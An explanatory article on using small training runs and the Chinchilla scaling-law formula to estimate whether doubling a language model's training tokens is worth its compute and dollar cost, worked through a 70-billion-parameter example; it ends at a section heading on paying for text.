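# Using small training runs to estimate whether more training tokens are worth their cost

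## The decision and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by training it on an enormous body of text. The program predicts each next piece of the text, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make later predictions more accurate. The quality of the result depends mostly on the size of the program and the amount of training text, and increasing either costs money.

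Before committing to a large run, developers train much smaller models, record how the error falls as the models and the amount of training text grow, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size they are considering. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) ranks scaling laws among the most important tools for judging a choice without a full-scale run. One such choice is how much text to train on.

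The developer has a model size in mind and a dataset available, and must choose the token budget, D. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the total number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. A bigger budget should give a better model, and the developer wants to know how much better before paying for it.

Developers have two reasons to choose the number of training tokens before a large run starts, rather than watch the error fall and stop when the gains get too small. The first is that large runs are expensive. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is "typically only feasible to train these large models once". The second is that the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is, normally falls on a schedule based on the planned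 number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% too long left models clearly worse. A developer who plans for 2.8 trillion tokens and stops at 1.4 trillion therefore ends with a worse model than one who planned for 1.4 trillion.

The small runs also cost money. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, rather than the final training run, now make up most of the cost of developing a model.

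### What the money can buy

"More tokens" can mean several things. The simplest is more new text of the same kind, which increases both D and the number of unique tokens, U, where each token of the dataset is counted once. If the developer has no more text, the model can train on the old text again. Each full pass through the dataset is an epoch. A second epoch takes as much computing as the first but adds nothing to U, so it is probably worth less.

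A developer can also add different text, such as more computer code or a more heavily filtered web collection. This changes the data recipe, meaning the choice of sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing. It can change how quickly the model learns as well as how long it trains.

The remaining option is to keep the same text and spend the money on a larger model, meaning one with more parameters (N), the adjustable numbers that training sets. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Around 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test they tried. A smaller model also takes less memory and costs less each time it is used, whereas the developer pays for extra training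 tokens only once.

### Loss

To compare these purchases, developers need a measure of error. The usual one is loss, the average error in predicting the next token of held-out text, meaning text the model did not train on. For each token the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the held-out text contains the words "the kettle is boiling over":

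- After "the kettle is", the model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.50. The loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69.
- After "the kettle is boiling", it gives "over" a probability of 0.10. The loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30.

The average loss over the two tokens is 1.50. Lower is better, and a model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. Loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the natural log of perplexity, which here is e^1.50, or about 4.5. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens each time.

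### Compute

The cost side starts with a count of arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive a simple rule. To make a prediction for one token, the program uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters, the backward pass, takes about twice as much again, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

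C = 6 × N × D operations.

The rule leaves out some computation, mainly a part that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimate, which is close enough for planning.

In this formula, doubling either the parameters N or the tokens D doubles the compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore chooses among combinations of N and D that have the same product.

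### Power laws, and where the idea came from

A quantity y falls as a power law in x when y = c / x^k, where c and k are positive constants. Doubling x always multiplies y by 2^−k, so y falls faster when k is larger. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and it is appealing largely because a straight line is easy to extend. If x is the amount of training data and y is the model's error, doubling the data halves the error when k = 1, cuts it by 29% when k = 0.5, and cuts it by less than 5% when k = 0.07.

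The practice is older than language models. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories had to decide whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training on a database of 60,000 examples. They trained it on no more than 12,000 examples, fitted a power law that levelled off at a fixed error, and extended it to 60,000. The forecast error was less than half that of their older network, so they ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) showed that power laws describe deep learning across machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team, at Baidu, trained on slices of each dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and proposed using the resulting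 curves to decide whether, and how far, to enlarge a dataset. Kaplan and colleagues extended the approach to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and found smooth power laws in model size, data and compute, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of up to 23 billion tokens.

Theoretical work had often predicted exponents of 1 or 1/2, as Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* notes, but Hestness and colleagues measured 0.06 to 0.09 for language models and concluded that significant gains would take far more data. Later results are of the same order of magnitude. Choshen and colleagues cite an experiment on models of 400 million parameters in which doubling the training tokens lowered the loss by roughly 4%. Whether to double the training bill depends on how much a loss reduction of a few percent is worth.

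### The three-term formula

A power law in D alone cannot separate the effect of text from the effect of model size. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted both at once, with a formula that Lourie and colleagues describe as the most widely used:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss the formula predicts for a model of N parameters trained on D tokens. The other five letters are constants, which researchers choose so that the formula matches the losses of the small runs as closely as possible.

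E is the irreducible loss, the level the curve approaches as model size and data grow without limit. Even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because text is never fully predictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", for example. We can't observe E directly, so we estimate it by extrapolating from the fitted curve.

A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training because a network with N parameters can represent only so much. B/D^β is the error due to limited training, since the model has made a finite number of adjustments on a finite sample of text. The two errors add, and more tokens reduce only B/D^β, so a model of a given size can never get below E + A/N^α, however long it trains.

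In the formula, new text of the same kind raises D, and a larger model raises N. Different text may change any of the constants, since they are specific to one data recipe. The formula contains D but not U, so it predicts the same benefit from repeating a page as from adding a new one. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs of less than one epoch, so the fit didn't include repeated passes over the data.

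The last term always shrinks as D grows, but more and more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues put β at 0.28, so each doubling of the tokens cuts the term by about 18% (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82). Each doubling also adds twice as many tokens as the one before. The table starts the term at 100 and counts tokens in units of the first budget.

| Token budget | What remains of the last term | Extra tokens bought | Gain per unit of extra tokens |
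|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 82 | 1 | 18 |
| 4 | 68 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 56 | 4 | 3 |

Halving the term takes nearly twelve times as many tokens. An informal explanation is that a model learns common words and constructions early because they appear often, and what it still has to learn is so rare that any one additional token seldom contains it. Hestness and colleagues make the related point that, to beat the power law, a model would have to extract more from each additional example as the number of examples grew.

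Hoffmann and colleagues chose the formula's shape partly because its three parts follow from a standard way of splitting up prediction error. Theory for simple cases suggests exponents of about 1/2 for both penalties. The fitted values are lower, at 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for tokens, so real training improves more slowly than the theory suggests.

These exponents are not directly comparable with the older ones. Kaplan and colleagues did not include E in their equation, so their data exponent of 0.095 describes the decline of the whole loss, while 0.28 describes the decline of only the part that tokens can remove. The two groups also disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. More generally, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting* that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the fitted law, and therefore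 a study's conclusions.

### The running example

A developer plans to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same figures as Chinchilla, and must decide whether to double the token budget to 2.8 trillion.

This 2022 configuration serves as the example because Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants of their fit: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They fitted these to more than 400 small runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The target run, the large run whose result the developer wants to forecast, has over four times the parameters of the largest small run and nearly three times the tokens of the longest.

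At 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94,

a perplexity of about 7. Only the 0.163 is within reach of extra tokens. If the formula is right, that is the most that any amount of further text could take off the loss of this model, and a doubling would win a fraction of it.

The original run takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A computing cluster that sustained 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about a week. Doubling the tokens would mean paying for about another week and would raise the tokens per parameter, D divided by N, from 20 to 40.

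Recent models train on far more tokens. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 and 3.1 on 15.6 trillion, and Alibaba used up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year. It estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 850 times the compute of the running example. The arithmetic is the same for such models, but the constants from 2022 need rechecking.

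Another complication is where the extra tokens would come from. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens covered its main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but only about a fifth of the news and an eighth of the code. These shares imply that the whole collection holds roughly 2.4 trillion unique tokens. A budget of 2.8 trillion would exhaust it even if the developer used every page, and keeping the same mixture would force repeats much sooner. The simplest version of the question treats the second 1.4 trillion tokens as new text like the first, which assumes that the developer has found more data.

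## Designing the small runs and fitting the curve

To forecast the running example, a developer first picks a handful of model sizes and token budgets far below 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. At each size they tune the hyperparameters, which are settings (such as the learning rate) chosen before training starts. They then train the models, fit the formula to the losses from all but the largest runs, and check its predictions against those largest runs. The choices made at each step can change the forecast. Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's team made different choices and ended up giving opposite advice on whether to add parameters or tokens.

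### Which sizes, and how many tokens each

Most published scaling-law studies are small. Of the 51 that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. The surveyed studies that reported how many runs they fitted a law to had between four and several hundred, and usually fewer than 50.

If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

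In July 2026 Stella Biderman, who heads the research group EleutherAI, asked practitioners whether small models of different sizes should all train on the same number of tokens or on the same number of tokens per parameter. A developer can use the three-term formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to work out what they can learn from each design.

If every model trains on 100 billion tokens, the data term B/D^β is the same for all of them (0.34 with Hoffmann's constants), so no fit can separate it from the irreducible loss E. As the models grow, their losses level off towards 2.03 instead of 1.69, the value of E. The developer can then estimate the value of extra parameters at that token budget, but not of extra tokens.

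Now suppose every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Both errors shrink together as the models grow. If the two exponents were equal, say 0.3, the formula would collapse to

L = E + (A + B/20^0.3) / N^0.3,

and the fit could find only the sum in the brackets. That is enough to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model at the same ratio. But the developer wants to go from 20 tokens per parameter to 40, and for that they need to know how much of the model's 0.246 of reducible loss comes from limited training. If none of it does, doubling the tokens gains nothing. If all of it does, doubling gains 0.046. Runs at a single ratio fit both stories equally well. Hoffmann's exponents do differ a little (0.34 and 0.28), so in principle the split leaves a trace, but the trace is a slight bend in the curve that ordinary noise would hide.

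| Design | What the fit can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens at every size | The value of parameters | The value of tokens; E |
| Same tokens per parameter at every size | The value of growing both together | How the gain divides between them |
| One size, several token budgets | The value of tokens at that size | The value of parameters; E |
| Several sizes, several budgets at each | All five constants | – |

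The third design looks well suited to the running example, since it varies the number of training tokens, which is what the developer is thinking of buying. But it assumes that extra tokens lower the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model by the same absolute amount, as the formula implies by putting N and D in separate terms. Only the grid in the last row lets a developer check this assumption.

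Li and colleagues refitted the same data with some runs removed to test how the choice of ratios affects the result. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law put the best ratio for large compute budgets below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, the best ratio came out above 22. They recommend a wide spread of ratios at every level of compute. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests 24 published designs, sorted by how many distinct ratios each one contains. One design from 2025 has only one ratio, 100 tokens per parameter, which its paper lists as a caveat.

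Testing a grid of model sizes and token-to-parameter ratios need not take much more compute than testing each size at a single ratio. Lourie and colleagues train every model to 32 tokens per parameter and save a copy every 4 tokens per parameter, so one run at each size gives results at eight ratios. The small runs have to use the same mix of text as the target run, and if the target run will repeat its text, they should repeat theirs the same number of times.

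### Tuning each size

The formula is meant to give the lowest loss that good hyperparameters can reach for any N and D. A badly tuned run has a higher loss than that, and the fit does not correct for the difference. If the small models are worse tuned than the larger ones, the fitted curve falls too steeply, and the developer overestimates how much scaling up will lower the loss.

*Small-Scale Experiments*, which Lourie's team published in August 2026 and revised in October, measures how much tuning is enough. The team trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about twice the size of the last. For every run, they drew seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, including the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and the length of the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak. They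 tried between 826 and 934 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, fitted the law to the best results, and used it to predict the best loss at the larger sizes.

With only 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 it had begun to appear, but the team could not estimate it reliably. With 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Using the full search, the typical error at 268 million parameters, eight times the largest model in the fit, was about 0.004 bits per character. (Bits per character is the same loss in other units: base-2 logarithms, averaged over characters instead of tokens.)

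So many trials are needed because good settings are rare in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random combinations would therefore all miss that range 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. With sixteen combinations, the miss rates fall to 27% and under 1%.

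Lourie and colleagues explain the trend by counting the independent combinations of hyperparameters that affect the loss. A model may have seven hyperparameters but only two or three such combinations, and the number falls towards one as models get larger. The researchers use this number to calculate how many random trials tuning takes. If 100 trials get a developer within a certain distance of the best loss when there are two combinations, 14 are enough when there is one, and about 860 are needed when there are three. The calculation ignores random variation between runs with identical settings, which would make these figures less precise.

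All this tuning takes little compute compared with a target run. The team's 3,494 runs at the four smallest sizes took roughly as much compute as a single billion-parameter model put through the same procedure, or around a thousandth of the running example's 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

Li and colleagues recommend using the same learning rate for all models, or changing it with model size by a set formula, rather than tuning it for each run. When they swept the learning rate at each model size and training budget and fitted a scaling law to the best results, the fit was less stable than with a fixed learning rate. They suspect that none of the learning rates they tried was the true best one, so each model fell short of its best by a different amount.

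That guess fits Lourie's results rather well. Lourie's team couldn't estimate a law with 4 or 16 combinations either, and a sweep over eight values of one hyperparameter falls between those numbers. Li's team only compared its fits with the published laws, whereas Lourie's team tested its fits on larger runs. The evidence favours thorough tuning for a developer who can run hundreds of trials at small sizes, but Li's advice is probably sound for one who can run only eight.

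### Recording the loss

Each run should contribute only its final loss to the curve. Copies of the model saved during a run, called checkpoints, would provide dozens more data points without extra training. But the learning rate is still high at the halfway point, so a checkpoint saved there has a higher loss than a finished run with the same number of tokens.

Choshen and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They collected the training records of 485 models in more than 40 families. Models in a family share an architecture and a data source and differ only in size and number of training tokens. They then fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, usually leaving out the largest models in a family and predicting their losses from the rest. Laws fitted to checkpoints from throughout training predicted much better than laws fitted only to the ends of runs, despite the mismatch in learning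 rate.

The very beginning of training is an exception because losses there fluctuate and sometimes rise. For Meta's OPT models and EleutherAI's Pythia models, the prediction error exceeded 15% with losses from the first 10 billion tokens included and was 4–10% without them. Lourie's team likewise dropped the two shortest of its eight budgets because short runs fitted the law poorly.

Li's team, using their own models and another group's, found checkpoints less dependable. Whether checkpoints steadied the fit depended on the other choices. Lourie's team avoids this problem by starting a short extra phase of training from each checkpoint, a quarter as long as the training so far, in which the learning rate falls almost to zero. One long run thus produces eight finished results. Finishing the runs this way cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, far more than any other refinement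 they tried except the tuning itself.

Choshen's team also suggest training the target model itself for about 30% of its budget and extrapolating, which leaves only the token term to estimate. For a 2.8-trillion-token run, that means training on 840 billion tokens, at 60% of the cost of the original 1.4-trillion-token plan. Because the run is already under way by then, this method helps a developer decide whether to continue it but not whether to start it.

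### Fitting the formula

For example, with Hoffmann's constants, a model with 1 billion parameters has predicted losses of 2.695, 2.580 and 2.485 at 10, 20 and 40 billion training tokens. The first doubling lowers the loss by 0.115 and the second by 0.095, which is 0.83 times as much. Each doubling multiplies the token term by 2^−β, so β must be about 0.28. A developer can then use β and the losses to work out B and the level at which the curve flattens.

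Small errors in the measured losses can greatly change the estimate of β. If poor tuning makes the middle loss 0.01 too high, an error of 0.4%, the two gains become equal, β comes out at zero, and the fitted curve never flattens. If the middle loss is 0.01 too low, β comes out at 0.56, twice the true value. Spacing the budgets further apart reduces this sensitivity. When each budget is eight times the last instead of twice, the same errors move β only between 0.23 and 0.33, but the longest run needs 16 times as many tokens as it would with doubling.

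With dozens of runs there is no exact solution, so an algorithm searches for the five constants that minimise the total mismatch between predicted and measured losses. Researchers score the mismatch differently. Choshen's team squared the errors, which means one bad run can distort the whole curve. Hoffmann's team used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also uses the Huber loss, and keeps only the best learning rate for each combination of model size, batch size and token budget. It then fits the law five times and averages the five predictions. Li's team found that the choice of score affected the results less than most other decisions.

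The starting point of the search matters more, because the algorithm can settle on constants that are better than their neighbours but not the best available. Hoffmann's team started the search from a grid of 4,500 guesses. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of Hoffmann's data points from a figure, repeated the fit, and could not reproduce the published constants. Li's team refitted the same points and found that a search started from Hoffmann's published constants stayed close to them, while one started from the whole grid reached a different law that matched the points better. The running example uses the published constants because they are the standard reference, but the same runs can support a different law.

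The constants are hard to estimate partly because a larger A with a steeper α gives nearly the same curve over the range of the small runs as a smaller A with a shallower α. Across their model families, Choshen and colleagues found that A is almost linearly related to α, and B usually is to β, so three numbers capture more than 99% of the variation in all five constants. E is the least stable of the five.

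One remedy is to fit fewer constants, for example by forcing α and β to be equal. In Li's refits this usually brought the law closer to Hoffmann's, but Lourie's team found that it slightly improved predictions at 268 million parameters and worsened them at the sizes just below. Another remedy is to reuse constants from other model families. Choshen's team did this for A and α, fitted the rest to checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, and predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For OPT, the same method gave errors of 37% when they predicted the 175-billion-parameter model from one with 8.7 billion.

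Many researchers take logarithms of the data and fit a straight line, which is simpler than fitting the curve directly. Li's team advises against this because taking logs distorts the errors, exaggerating those at small values.

### Testing on runs left out of the fit

A formula with five constants will fit almost any handful of points, so it should be judged by how well it predicts runs that were not used to choose the constants. These should preferably be larger runs, since the developer means to extrapolate upwards. Lourie's team used models of 4 to 34 million parameters for fitting, 67 and 134 million for choosing between fitting methods, and 268 million for one final test. The models used to choose a method need to be separate from those used for the final test, because a team that tries many methods and keeps the one that best predicts the largest models has in effect fitted to those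 models too.

Judging by Choshen's study, an error of about 4% is a good test result for a scaling law. The study's baseline forecast, that the target model would do no better than the best small model, was off by 18% on average. The team doubts that anyone can get much below 4%, because two runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ in loss by up to 3.5%.

A 4% error is too large to settle the running example directly. On a loss of 1.94 it is 0.08, about half of the total reduction in loss that unlimited tokens could achieve. But the developer wants the difference between two points on one curve, and an error that raises both forecasts equally cancels out. Choshen and colleagues make a similar point about comparing candidate models.

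"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation" recommends training at least five models, and more if possible. Larger models generally predict better, but one unusual run of any size can distort the fit, as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model did in several cases. For the GPT, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest within 10%. The paper recommends spending money on additional sizes rather than on repeating each size with different random seeds, because additional sizes both average out the noise and widen the range.

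Lourie's team calculated how errors at each size affect the forecast. With four evenly spaced sizes, a straight line fitted on a logarithmic graph, and a forecast one step beyond the largest size, an error in the loss at the largest size passes into the forecast in full. Errors at the smallest and second-largest sizes pass through at half strength, and an error at the second-smallest has no effect. After also accounting for the compute each run needs and how hard it is to tune, they find that the best plan gives the smallest size the most runs and the largest size the most compute. If a run at each size takes four times the compute of a run at the size below, the largest size gets about three times the total compute of the one below it but only four-fifths as many runs. They have not yet tested the plan experimentally, and it assumes a pure power law with no unknown E.

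*Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) replaces the fixed plan with a method called SL², which chooses the small runs one at a time. After each run, it uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the next, aiming for accurate predictions at the target size rather than precise estimates of the constants. In one test, it found the same optimum as the full set of runs with a small fraction of the compute.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

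Papers by Li and colleagues and by Lourie and colleagues both start from the same mistake in earlier scaling advice. In 2020 Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. As Hoffmann's team summarised the rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's team concluded in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. If compute doubles, Kaplan's rule gives roughly 1.7 times the parameters and 1.2 times the tokens, and Hoffmann's gives 1.4 times each. Developers who followed Kaplan's rule built models, including Gopher, that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

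The formulas differed to begin with. Kaplan's team used

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D,

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are the fitted constants. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a web essay, blames the missing E for bias in the early exponents. And because the two shortfalls add up inside the bracket, the gain from extra tokens depends on model size, which it does not in the three-term formula. When Li's team tried to fit Kaplan's formula to their own data, it kept returning an absurd answer, that the best number of training tokens is one. They suspect that Kaplan's paper leaves out details the procedure needs.

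The formula was probably not the main cause. Hoffmann's team pointed to their use of larger models, later checkpoints, a different learning-rate schedule and token counts that varied between runs. Two 2024 papers then looked for the cause more directly.

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to the small size of the models and the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model contains a table, the embedding, with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and Kaplan's team left it out of N. This hardly matters in a large model, but the table can be most of a small one. In Lourie's seven models, a similar table at the output end makes up 93% of the parameter count for the smallest and 19% for the largest. The models span a 78-fold range of sizes if the count includes that table and a 950-fold range if it doesn't.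 A researcher who left the table out would think that the best model size grows much faster with compute than it does.

Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, identified four causes of the discrepancy: how long the learning rate takes to warm up, whether it decreases at the end, which parameters researchers count, and how well they tune each model size. For example, a fixed-length warm-up takes up a much larger share of a short run than of a long one. Porian's team could reproduce either result by changing these settings, which is strong evidence that they found the right causes, though each of their scaling laws is based on only 16 runs.

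Lourie's team tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable law. But they were predicting losses at sizes fairly close to their small runs, where different constants can give similar predictions. Li's team refitted Porian's data with and without the embedding and compared the recommended model sizes at very large budgets, where the laws moved further and further apart. How parameters are counted therefore matters for the developer in the running example, who is extrapolating a long way. It is safest to use one definition of N throughout and make sure it matches the one behind any constants borrowed from elsewhere.

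Later studies have mostly agreed with Hoffmann that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Lourie's team cite Google's report on its PaLM 2 model and work by the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples.

### A checklist

The dispute took years to resolve partly because neither team had published enough for others to repeat the work. Li's team found that this was normal. Of the 51 papers it reviewed, 40 described the model training, 28 described the curve fitting, and 19 included analysis code. Only 17 provided the measured scores or the checkpoints, and most did not meaningfully test the fitted law.

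Their remedy is a checklist in four parts, which works equally well for a developer reviewing an internal forecast:

- The formula: which variables it relates, which constants the fit has to find, and whether it assumes that model size and tokens act separately.
- The training: how many models, at which sizes, on how much text and from where, whether any text repeats, how the team counted parameters and compute, and how it chose hyperparameters at each size.
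- The measurements: which checkpoints went into the fit, on what held-out text the team measured the loss, and whether anyone smoothed or interpolated the numbers.
- The fit: how the team scored errors, which algorithm it used and from which starting points, which runs it dropped, and how it tested the result.

Li and colleagues varied nearly every item on the list and saw no clear pattern in how the fitted law changed. They recommend using a wide spread of ratios and a fixed learning rate, fitting fewer constants at a time, starting the search from many different guesses, and not mixing results from different tests or datasets in one fit, though they warn that following this advice guarantees nothing.

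## Calculating what extra tokens are worth against what they cost

Once a developer has constants that predict held-out runs well, the value of extra tokens follows from a little algebra. In the three-term formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, only the last term changes when the developer multiplies the token budget by k and keeps the model the same size. It shrinks from B/D^β to B/(kD)^β, which is its old value times k^−β. So the loss falls by

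gain = (B/D^β) × (1 − k^−β).

The extra tokens number (k − 1) × D, and each takes 6N operations, so

extra compute = 6 × N × (k − 1) × D.

The return on extra tokens is the gain divided by the price of the extra compute. E, the hardest constant to estimate, does not appear in the gain. An error in E can still affect the gain, though, because the fit usually shifts B and β to compensate.

The running example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the last term of the loss formula is 0.163. Doubling the tokens multiplies that term by 2^−0.28, or 0.824, which lowers the loss by 0.029, from 1.937 to 1.908, and perplexity from 6.9 to 6.7. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu's team, re-estimates the constants from the same runs, and its values give a smaller gain. Doubling the tokens also doubles the compute,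 adding 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

### From operations to dollars

Developers mostly train on graphics processors, or GPUs, which they often rent by the hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to dollars like this:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak a real training run achieves. One estimate for Nvidia's H800 chip uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilisation of 15% to 35%. The H100 has the same peak but faster memory and faster links between chips, so its utilisation is probably near the top of that range or above it.

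Rental prices vary by source. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At 25% utilisation, doubling the tokens takes about 660,000 GPU-hours, which cost $1.8 million at $2.74 an hour. The cost falls to $1.3 million at 35% utilisation and rises to $3.0 million at 15%. Prices can also change between planning a run and starting it. In September 2026 the cloud company Nebius announced its second price rise in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

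Taking $1.8 million as the price of 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the formula gives these returns:

| New token budget | Fall in loss | Extra cost | Cost per 0.001 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 trillion | 0.010 | $0.45 million | $46,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.029 | $1.8 million | $63,000 |
| 5.6 trillion | 0.052 | $5.4 million | $103,000 |
| 11.2 trillion | 0.072 | $12.7 million | $176,000 |

The last column averages over all the extra tokens, so it understates what the last ones cost for each reduction in loss. At 1.4 trillion tokens, 1% more costs $18,000 and lowers the loss by 0.00046, or about $40,000 per thousandth of loss. At 2.8 trillion, the next 1% costs $96,000 per thousandth. A developer who would pay $70,000 for a thousandth might approve the doubling because the average is $63,000, but the best stopping point is about 2.2 trillion tokens, since further tokens cost more than the developer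 thinks they are worth.

The formula gives the cost of reducing loss by a thousandth, but not the value, which depends on what the model can do at the lower loss and what those abilities earn. Developers have to supply the value themselves, and it is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

### Tokens or parameters

Even if $1.8 million for 0.029 is acceptable, a larger model might be a better buy. Because training takes 6 × N × D operations, raising N by 1% costs the same as raising D by 1%. The formula gives the effect of each on the loss:

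- 1% more tokens lowers it by about 0.01 × β × B/D^β.
- 1% more parameters lowers it by about 0.01 × α × A/N^α.

If tokens do more, the developer should shift compute from parameters to tokens, and the reverse if parameters do more. The loss is as low as the budget allows when the two effects are equal:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

A model at this balance is called compute-optimal. In the running example 1% more tokens lowers the loss by 0.00046 and 1% more parameters by 0.00028, so tokens are the better purchase. Here are four ways to use twice the original compute, with the fall in loss measured from the original 1.937:

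| Option | Parameters | Tokens | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the tokens | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.029 |
| Increase both by 41% | 99 billion | 2.0 trillion | 0.024 |
| Double the parameters | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.018 |
| Start again with the best split | 44 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.031 |

Doubling the training tokens lowers the loss nearly as much as splitting the same extra compute optimally between tokens and model size. The loss changes slowly near the best split, so a developer whose model is 1.5 times too large or too small ends up with only slightly higher loss. This helps because the best split is uncertain.

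Hoffmann and colleagues solved the balance condition for any compute budget C and found that the best model size grows as C^0.46 and the best token count as C^0.54. For Gopher's budget, which was close to that of the running example, their formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters. But they trained Chinchilla with 70 billion, close to the sizes they got from their other two methods.

One of those methods does not use the formula. The team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and at each budget trained models of many sizes, giving every model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, the final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because models that are too small can't use their tokens well and models that are too large run out of compute before training on enough text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest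 point as the best model size, and extended the line through those points to larger budgets.

For a 67-billion-parameter model, the valley method puts the balance at 1.7 trillion tokens and the formula puts it at 4.1 trillion. The published explanation for the difference is that the fitting procedure gave more weight to the runs with the most compute, where the best model size was growing more slowly. Recomputing the formula with the published constants gives about 7 trillion, presumably because the exponents were rounded to two decimal places. The familiar rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 1.3 trillion, close to the valley estimate.

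By both methods, the balance for a model of this size is above 1.4 trillion tokens, so the extra money is better spent on tokens than on parameters. The methods differ on the size of the advantage. By the valley method it is slight, and doubling the tokens would take the model somewhat past balance.

The team also tested its allocation directly at a small scale. For 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's rule gave a model size of 4.68 billion parameters, while Hoffmann's third method, which picks the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, gave 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

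### Paying for the text

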